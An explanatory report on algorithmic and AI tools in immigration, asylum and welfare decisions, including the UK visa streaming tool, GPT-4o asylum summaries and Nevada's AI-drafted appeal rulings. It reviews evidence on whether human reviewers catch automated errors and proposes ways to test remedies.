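Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. The gap could have arisen because the tool was accurate or because officers trusted an inaccurate one. To find out which, the Home Office would have needed officers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the colours. Officers did not follow the red rating automatically, since they approved nearly half of those applications, whereas the banks in the SCHUFA case almost always refused people with low scores. Croydon approved a larger share of red applications to settle in Britain (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%), although that difference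 could be chance if the numbers were small.

### Which decisions managers checked

Managers had to check decisions that departed from the rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. In those two months there were about 490 green refusals and 3,120 red approvals. Croydon had five managers, so each would have had to review about 18 of these decisions every working day.

The managers did not have to review the roughly 3,300 red refusals or 13,000 green approvals, except as part of general quality checks. The targeted checks therefore did not cover applicants whom the tool had wrongly rated red and an officer had then wrongly refused. Bolt warned that these checks took no account of confirmation bias, by which he meant an officer's unconscious reluctance to look for or properly weigh evidence against the rating.

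Approving a red application also meant more work. When officers approved an amber or red case, they were supposed to keep copies of the documents they had relied on, such as bank statements. In Croydon they had to do the photocopying themselves, and the daily targets allowed no time for it. Officers who refused an application had to write a notice giving reasons, but a red refusal did not trigger a manager's check.

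When inspectors disputed some of the decisions they sampled, managers appeared to cite the colour rating to defend them. This defence is circular if the rating influenced the decision. A manager could avoid the problem by reading the documents before looking at the rating.

Bolt recommended that the Home Office address confirmation bias in green approvals. Doing so would help it find people it should have refused, but the same bias could lead officers to refuse red applicants who qualified, and those applicants needed a check at least as much. The Home Office accepted three of his five recommendations in full and two in part.

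### How past refusals can cause new ones

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 from each do not qualify. The tool rates everyone from the first country red because officers refused many of its citizens the year before, and everyone from the second country green. Officers examine the red applications more closely and give them less benefit of the doubt, so they refuse 250 people from the first country and 40 from the second. If those refusals go back into the tool, the first country looks more than six times as risky as the second, although the applicants were equally likely to qualify. The tool then rates its citizens red again the next year, and the new refusals seem to confirm the rating.

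Data on what visitors do after they arrive would be a safer basis than refusal data, because it records the visitors' own conduct rather than officials' judgements. But only people who get a visa can show that they leave on time. Istanbul had a "super green" category for people who had travelled to Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances. Someone wrongly refused a visa could not acquire that travel history, so one mistake could make the next application harder.

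The Home Office could have tested the ratings by checking whether the 3,120 red-rated applicants whom Croydon approved in those two months went home on time. If they did so as often as green-rated visitors, the tool was exaggerating their risk. The department had a poor record of collecting such evidence. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* found that the department had not systematically compared the quality of decisions before and after moving the work to fewer offices.

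The charity argued in its legal challenge that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign" (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). The decision took effect on 7 August (Euronews, *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). Because the government withdrew the tool before a hearing, no judge ruled on the charity's arguments.

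### Accepting and rejecting IPIC's recommendations

Immigration enforcement staff use a different tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to find the next case or action to consider. It filters records using set rules and lists the results in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects a recommendation depending on whether the action is appropriate.

After a year of freedom of information requests, the campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training documents. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* explains that officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They can also change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. The Home Office's own account, in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), adds a step on the other side:

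| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Not required | Required |
| Time to change the answer | Shorter | Longer |
| Work afterwards | Staff must enter the action in the main casework system | No action to enter |

The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation matters most when an official doubts the recommendation but isn't sure it is wrong. Suppose she receives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and it takes ten seconds to accept one and two minutes to reject one with an explanation. Accepting everything takes about 17 minutes. Accepting the 80 right ones and rejecting the 20 wrong ones takes about 53 minutes, not counting time spent reading the files. She will probably still reject an obvious mistake, such as a recommendation about someone who has died, but the extra time gives her a reason to accept a recommendation when a date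 merely looks odd.

The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also points out that staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter the action elsewhere before it takes effect. If the same official makes that entry and it takes three minutes, accepting is more work than rejecting, which gives her an incentive to reject. But if a colleague makes the entry, accepting still takes the first official ten seconds, and the colleague may assume that she has checked the case. Timing accepting and rejecting from start to finish would show which is easier.

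The Information Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but he was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of its documents and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations. The Home Office told him that IPIC is not used to decide visa applications, removal directions or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and returns. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC suggests that an official review someone's bail conditions without suggesting what they should be.

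In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the group argues in its 94-page submission that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Home Office should keep requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, because designers can use the explanations to see where a rule is failing. It could ask for an equally short explanation of each acceptance. Officials should also have at least as long to withdraw an acceptance as a rejection, because acceptances are the decisions that can lead to enforcement against someone.

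An official also needs to read the file behind the recommendation. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records showed the wrong name, photograph or status. The Home Office checks its data and rules every year using random samples. These checks could reveal a common fault, but only somebody who opens the file is likely to notice an error in one person's record, such as the wrong photograph.

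### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum caseworkers have to read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office has given them two tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions using the department's notes on conditions in other countries.

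Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots between May and December 2024:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Confidence | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 79% confident that answers were accurate |

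Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23% who lacked full confidence in the summaries, only about six of the 26 people who replied, were therefore judging summaries that had already passed this check. Just 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information.

Quality reviewers examined a sample of decisions and found that a similar share were sound whether or not caseworkers had the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but it too applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so it does not show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the flawed 9%.

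The summary tool began operating on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris, the minister responsible, had answered an MP's question about error rates with the same 9% figure from the pilot. At that rate, caseworkers would receive 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000 if nobody screened them. The tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of the usual reviewing time, which was therefore about 72 minutes. Screening every summary could easily use up the time saved if a specialist had to read the whole transcript to check each one.

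### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a woman says on page 6 of her interview transcript that the police beat her in March, and on page 31 that they returned to her mother's house in June and asked where she was. The summary includes the beating but omits the June visit, which may be the best evidence that the police are still looking for her. A caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The caseworker might notice an invented visit because it didn't fit the rest of the account, but the account can still make sense when a real visit is left out.

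Omissions can also make an honest person look unreliable. If the woman first gives the wrong month and corrects it at the end of the interview, a summary that omits the correction will conflict with her written statement. The caseworker may then doubt her whole claim, even though the transcript includes her correction.

The government says caseworkers do not rely on the summary. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) states that they must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original. Both can be true, since a caseworker may read the whole transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary.

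The tool's safety depends on how she uses it. Some pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and it carries little risk if she has already read the transcript carefully. If she reads the summary first, she may skim the transcript for the events it mentions and miss page 31. If she is behind on her cases, she may not open the transcript at all. Her written decision could look equally thorough in all three cases, so a quality reviewer would have to read the transcript to notice what was missing. The users interviewed for the pilot did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are bad at reporting what they have overlooked.

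The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References would help a caseworker check a doubtful statement, but they would not reveal a fact the summary omits. The software could instead mark the passages of the transcript that the summary had not used, so that the caseworker could read them with particular care. The Home Office could also show the summary to the applicant, who is most likely to notice the missing visit. According to Alsherif and Deen, applicants are currently not told about the tools and can neither see nor correct the summaries.

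The policy search tool has a similar weakness if it leaves out a paragraph about the applicant's group. The Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full country note as well. Norris told Parliament in November 2025 that all asylum caseworkers already had access to the search tool before the summaries arrived.

*Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process*, published in March 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, concluded that both tools were probably unlawful. It argued, among other things, that they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not merely index the evidence, according to a passage quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service. A lawyer's opinion for a campaign group is not a court ruling, but the distinction is a good one. A caseworker with an index of every mention of the police can decide which ones matter, whereas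 a summary already reflects a choice about what to include.

The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for the tools, but Alsherif and Deen report that it has not published them. The department plans to publish updated performance results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report. Those results should include the error rate of summaries that no specialist has screened.

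### Canada's automatic approvals

Canada lets software make part of a favourable decision on a visitor visa. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada began using the software in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022, the department extended it to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada.

An applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility includes whether she has enough money for the trip and is likely to leave afterwards. Admissibility covers grounds for keeping someone out, such as a serious criminal record or a security risk. The software applies rules that come partly from experienced officers and partly from patterns in past applications. If it classes an application as routine, it can find the applicant eligible without an officer's assessment, but an officer still checks admissibility and makes the final decision. For all other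 applications, an officer assesses both. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

The department's published assessment rates the system at level II, moderate impact, under the Canadian directive. That level does not require a person to make the final decision, so the department involves people more than it has to. The department reports that it assesses routine applications 87% faster. That figure measures speed on the easiest cases and does not measure accuracy or how applicants in the manual queue fare.

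The courts have so far looked mainly at the officer's decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because the officer had used Chinook, a separate program that displays information from many applications together. The Federal Court dismissed his case. It found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI had helped to assemble the material. Applicants therefore have a remedy for bad reasoning that appears in the file, but much less help if a triage system made the officer more suspicious, because the officer's reasons are unlikely to mention that.

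### Automating only the approvals

Approval-only automation protects applicants from being refused a visa by software alone. If the software wrongly classes a qualified applicant as complex, an officer can still approve the application. If it wrongly finds someone eligible, the error benefits the applicant and harms the immigration system, although the applicant must still pass the admissibility check.

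Approving green applications automatically could also free officers to spend longer on difficult cases. At Croydon's targets, deciding the 13,560 green applications took about 181 officer-days in two months. If software had approved them all and officers had spent that time on red applications, they would have had about 29 minutes for each instead of 17. But the software would have approved the roughly 490 green applicants whom officers refused, about one in 27, though some of them may have deserved a visa. Applicants would also have had more reason to give false answers that produced a green rating, so officers would still have needed to examine a random sample.

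Applicants left in the manual queue wait longer, and a visa may arrive too late for an event such as a sister's wedding. The officer may also doubt them more. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 applicants qualify, and the software approves 5,000 people, 4,900 of them correctly. The other 5,000 go to an officer, and 3,100 of them qualify. Qualified applicants now make up 62% of the officer's cases instead of 80%, although nobody's evidence has changed.

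An officer who knows this may count the same fact twice. If a woman is in the manual queue because she has never travelled abroad, the officer may reasonably give some weight to the lack of travel in her file. But if he also treats her presence in the queue as a warning, he counts her lack of travel against her twice. Hiding the software's reasons would not prevent this, because an officer who is asked to assess her eligibility can infer that the software did not approve her.

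The rules can also repeat past patterns of refusal. If officers used to refuse many people from one country, software that learned from their decisions will classify fewer of that country's citizens as routine. The software refuses none of them, but more of them have to wait for an officer and persuade the officer that they are eligible, while it automatically approves the eligibility of similar applicants from elsewhere.

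An agency can weaken the signal by mixing some routine applications into the manual queue without a label. Officers could then no longer assume that the software had flagged every application they saw. The agency would also learn how often officers refuse people the software would have found eligible, and could have a second officer decide those cases afresh to see whether the first officer or the software was right.

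## Experiments on whether officials correct wrong recommendations

When critics object to a visa rating or an AI summary, governments usually reply that an official still makes the decision. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that rely on this argument. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used by American courts and a child-welfare agency.

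Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely. No document requires an agency to find out before launch whether its staff can oversee the system.

Green argues that officials mostly can't correct wrong recommendations. Police watching a live facial recognition system in London accepted too many of its matches, judging them to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges rejected too many recommendations, often overriding risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. Neither a high nor a low override rate meant that people were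 catching mistakes.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even if officials follow it. The rule reassures the public about a system that nobody should have adopted, and it gives the agency an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of re-arrest, when sentencing. The court knew that such scores could be wrong or biased. It required a written warning with each score and trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve one.

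Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, the people who bought the system had given detectives the job of rejecting 24 false matches for every correct one.

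Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Green's alternative and the replies to it

Green doesn't want to remove the official and let the software decide. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they use it. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out altogether. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

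| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software mostly decides | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps | People decide alone |

If people and software will work together, the agency would have to test them together. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

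In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that agencies should use human overseers only in the kinds of cases where they have been proved to prevent harm.

Some legal scholars value human oversight for accountability and empathy as well as accuracy, and a claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her out. But an official who approves 200 refusals a day gives her little accountability or empathy.

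A better objection is that most of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A benefits officer can check the name on a payslip, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Reviewers may be much better at checking facts than at judging forecasts, and studies of bail decisions can't show whether they are. Green's tests would also take time. He would leave people in charge in the meantime, but they make mistakes too and don't have to pass such tests first.

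These objections weaken his general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not his demand for evidence, because if reviewers are good at checking payslips, an agency can show that they are.

### A school board and a teacher's score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 2,854 people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board and choose which of three new teachers would not get a permanent contract. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance.

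The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. They also made sure that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so that participants had to decide which to believe.

| Experiment | Participants | Dropped the lowest-scored teacher: algorithm's score | Dropped the lowest-scored teacher: consultants' score |
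|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Automation bias would have made the algorithm's scores more persuasive than the consultants'. Among citizens, the differences between the two were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants, and that difference probably wasn't due to chance.

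The researchers attribute the civil servants' distrust to the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch cabinet had resigned a month earlier. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of government algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance.

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scored teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typically Dutch one. Citizens of Dutch descent dropped her 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a teacher with a Dutch name and the same score. The source of the score, an algorithm or consultants, made no clear difference.

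This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the expected direction. On the usual two-sided test, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

Civil servants did the reverse, dropping El Amrani less often (5.0% of the time) than the teacher with a Dutch name (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But the survey panel had links to the government, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

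The experiment also cannot show whether anyone corrected a mistake, because the task had no right answer. A participant who kept the teacher with the low score may have saved a good teacher or rejected a sound prediction. The comparison with consultants shows only whether people trust machines more than experts. If officials trusted both equally and far too much, the experiment would still show no automation bias.

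The task was easier than casework in one important way, because the evidence against the score was beside it on the screen. An income-support officer has to suspect a problem before she opens the payslip that would reveal it.

### Professionals advised by a biased system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment using real money with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

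The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" system, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against an applicant.

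The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, in about 55% of choices. Choosing at random between the two applicants would match either system's recommendation half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission blog, therefore described the participants as having largely ignored the advice.

German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians, so ignoring biased advice was not enough to make their choices fair. The researchers found that human oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people could put back a preference the designers had removed.

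The incentives may have contributed, because a professional who suspected that the discriminatory advice was more accurate could expect to earn more by taking it. In the researchers' checks, the generic models made the right prediction for about 91% of applicants and the fair ones for 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not hold back a separate set of applicants for a final test. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

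Welfare officials apply statutes and can ask for more documents, while the professionals in this experiment had only the characteristics on the screen. Both groups probably face much the same pressure to serve their employer's goal first.

### People and AI across 106 experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations, but the results varied widely.

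People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better, as in the first section's arithmetic. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating something.

For an office that has no AI tool, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it. People with AI usually did better, so introducing a tool can improve the office's decisions. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older tools than agencies can buy now, and most of the tasks were very different from deciding a benefit or visa claim.

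### Overrides in Poland, Allegheny County and Kentucky

Records from real offices avoid the artificial setting, but it is harder to tell from them which recommendations were wrong.

Advisers in Poland's employment offices reportedly changed well under 1% of the categories that the profiling program assigned to job seekers. If the program had put 10% of people in the wrong category, advisers who changed a full 1%, all correctly, would have fixed only a tenth of its errors. Their review could have been effective only if the program was almost never wrong. Since some managers discouraged or prohibited changes, it is more likely that many errors went uncorrected.

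The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better results. Call workers there help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows them a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even though overriding a score often required a supervisor's approval.

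This is the best evidence here that officials can notice a wrong output in real work. But the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the program should have calculated, regardless of what later happened to the child. It also relied on an accident, so families with faulty scores may have differed from the others.

A 2011 reform in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which found that releases increased at first, but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar one for a Black defendant, the same pattern of selective adherence that the Dutch citizens seemed to show.

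### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers had to work with and what it cost them to disagree.

| Setting | Information besides the system's inputs | Cost of disagreeing | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch school board | Written evaluation on the same screen | None | Around nine in ten or more did not follow the score |
| Hiring and lending | None | Possibly lower pay | Followed fair and biased advice equally often |
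| Allegheny County | The call and other case information | Supervisor's approval in many cases | Followed faulty scores less often |
| Poland | Contact with the job seeker | Some managers' disapproval | Changed well under 1% |

An Allegheny call worker could compare the score with what the caller had just told her, so a low score on a report of serious injuries would look odd. The professionals in Italy and Germany had only the characteristics that the software had already used, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. Polish advisers could talk to the job seeker, but that helped little if the manager didn't want the category changed.

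Kentucky's judges had both information and authority, but they may also have had reason to treat a low score with more suspicion than a high one. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect public anger, while few people will hear about a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

Experience with the system probably matters too. Automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable tools every day, whereas the Dutch participants encountered their algorithm only once. An official who has seen 500 sound recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well. One-off experiments may therefore make reviewers look more independent than they would be after a year in the job.

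### AI-drafted unemployment rulings in Nevada

The Dutch and Joint Research Centre experiments and the three field studies tested scores, categories or yes/no recommendations. A language model can instead give the reviewer a complete ruling with reasons, which is harder to disregard than a number.

Nevada is using an AI system for unemployment benefit appeals. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation says the project began in April 2024 and that limited staff and strict legal standards made it hard to decide appeals on time. After an online hearing, software run by Google receives the transcript. According to Gizmodo, it searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals and drafts a decision for a state employee to check.

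The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch of the state's AI tool for unemployment appeals. The department was still rolling out the tool in March 2026, at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press story carried by Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

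An employee used to take about three hours to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the software takes five minutes. A critic quoted in a Windows Central headline argued that the state would get the savings it wants only if the review was "very cursory".

Whether the critic is right depends on how much time the state expects to save. A one-hour hearing produces a transcript of perhaps 9,000 words, which takes about 36 minutes to read. Comparing the draft with the evidence and the law might take another half hour, so a careful check would take just over an hour and still save the state nearly two hours per case. But if the state has planned its staffing around saving almost all of the three hours, the critic is right.

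Who checks the draft also matters. An official who ran the hearing has watched the witnesses and probably has a view before the draft arrives. A colleague who first learns of the case from the draft starts with only the software's account, and may read the transcript looking for evidence that supports it.

Mistakes at the appeal stage are especially serious because an appeal is supposed to correct earlier ones. If the department wrongly refuses a claim and the AI draft repeats the error, the employee reading the draft may be the last person in the department who could notice. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in *The Nevada Independent*, adds that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that software wrote the ruling.

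Nevada could largely settle whether its reviewers correct wrong drafts by having experienced officials decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the drafts. It could then publish how many drafts were wrong and how many of those the reviewers had changed. The software's accuracy alone would not show how often reviewers correct its errors.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study at a large Canadian child-welfare agency, where researchers used language models to track families' progress from service plans and daily case notes. The models could help trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, and they did worse as cases became more complex. The study did not test whether caseworkers could correct these errors. Its results suggest that reviewers will need to check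 which notes a model has selected. A caseworker who read only those notes could miss relevant information, as could an asylum officer with an incomplete summary.

Agencies can't solve this problem by looking up an AI agent's test scores. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examined more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, link those tasks as they are linked in an office, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all of these criteria.

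### Remedies that find errors, and remedies that only change agreement

A remedy can make officials agree with a system less often without making them better at spotting its mistakes. If officials distrust right and wrong recommendations equally, they will catch some errors but also reject some correct recommendations.

The aftermath of the Dutch scandal may be an example, because civil servants became warier of the algorithm than of consultants. But the experiment gave every participant a score that conflicted with the written evaluation, so it can't show whether they would also have rejected a score that the evidence supported.

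In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warnings did not make professionals rely less on the generic system. They knew that it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. This casts doubt on the Wisconsin court's solution, which also relied on a warning.

In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and in some studies they increased trust in wrong recommendations. One experiment found this effect even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. These studies all appeared before 2022, and none tested reviewers who had a document to check. Telling an officer "this payslip is in another person's name" gives her a fact to verify, which is more useful than a chart of each factor's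 weight.

Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer has better support. Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved the joint result, rather than only changing how often people agreed with the system. This plausibly works because an officer who has already written "grant" and then sees "refuse" has to find out why the two differ. The drawback is that she must do the whole job first, which in Nevada would use up the time the software is meant to save. A department could still require it for one case in ten, chosen at random.

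Green reports that training can reduce some forms of automation bias, but that the bias persists even after people have been trained and clearly instructed to verify the output. An annual training course is therefore weak evidence that an agency's reviewers are effective.

Making people answer for their decisions has also reduced automation bias, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The effect presumably depends on what they must justify. An official who must justify her decision to a claimant has a reason to read the file. But a Polish adviser had a reason to leave a category unchanged, because any change had to be justified to a disapproving manager. Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists both as practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

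The evidence for smaller caseloads is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice. Giving officers more time ought to help, but they may just read the same summary more slowly if the screen shows nothing new. Agencies can plant errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. This might also keep reviewers alert, but that effect needs a separate test.

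### Testing a remedy in one office

An agency could run such a test itself. Suppose it has 40 officers who review AI recommendations on income support, and it wants to know whether they correct more wrong recommendations when they decide first. It randomly assigns 20 officers to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, while the other 20 work as usual. It then adds invented claims with wrong recommendations to both groups' queues and makes sure that these claims can't trigger a payment or letter.

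If officers working as usual correct 30% of the planted errors, the agency would need about 160 planted errors in each group, or eight per officer, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%. It would need somewhat more if officers differ a lot. Relying on natural errors would take far longer. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, each group would have to handle about 3,200 real claims to meet 160 errors, and experts would have to decide all of those claims again to find them.

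The agency could use the same design to test smaller caseloads, a new explanation or a training course. In each test, it should also plant recommendations it knows are right and count how many the officers change, because otherwise an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.
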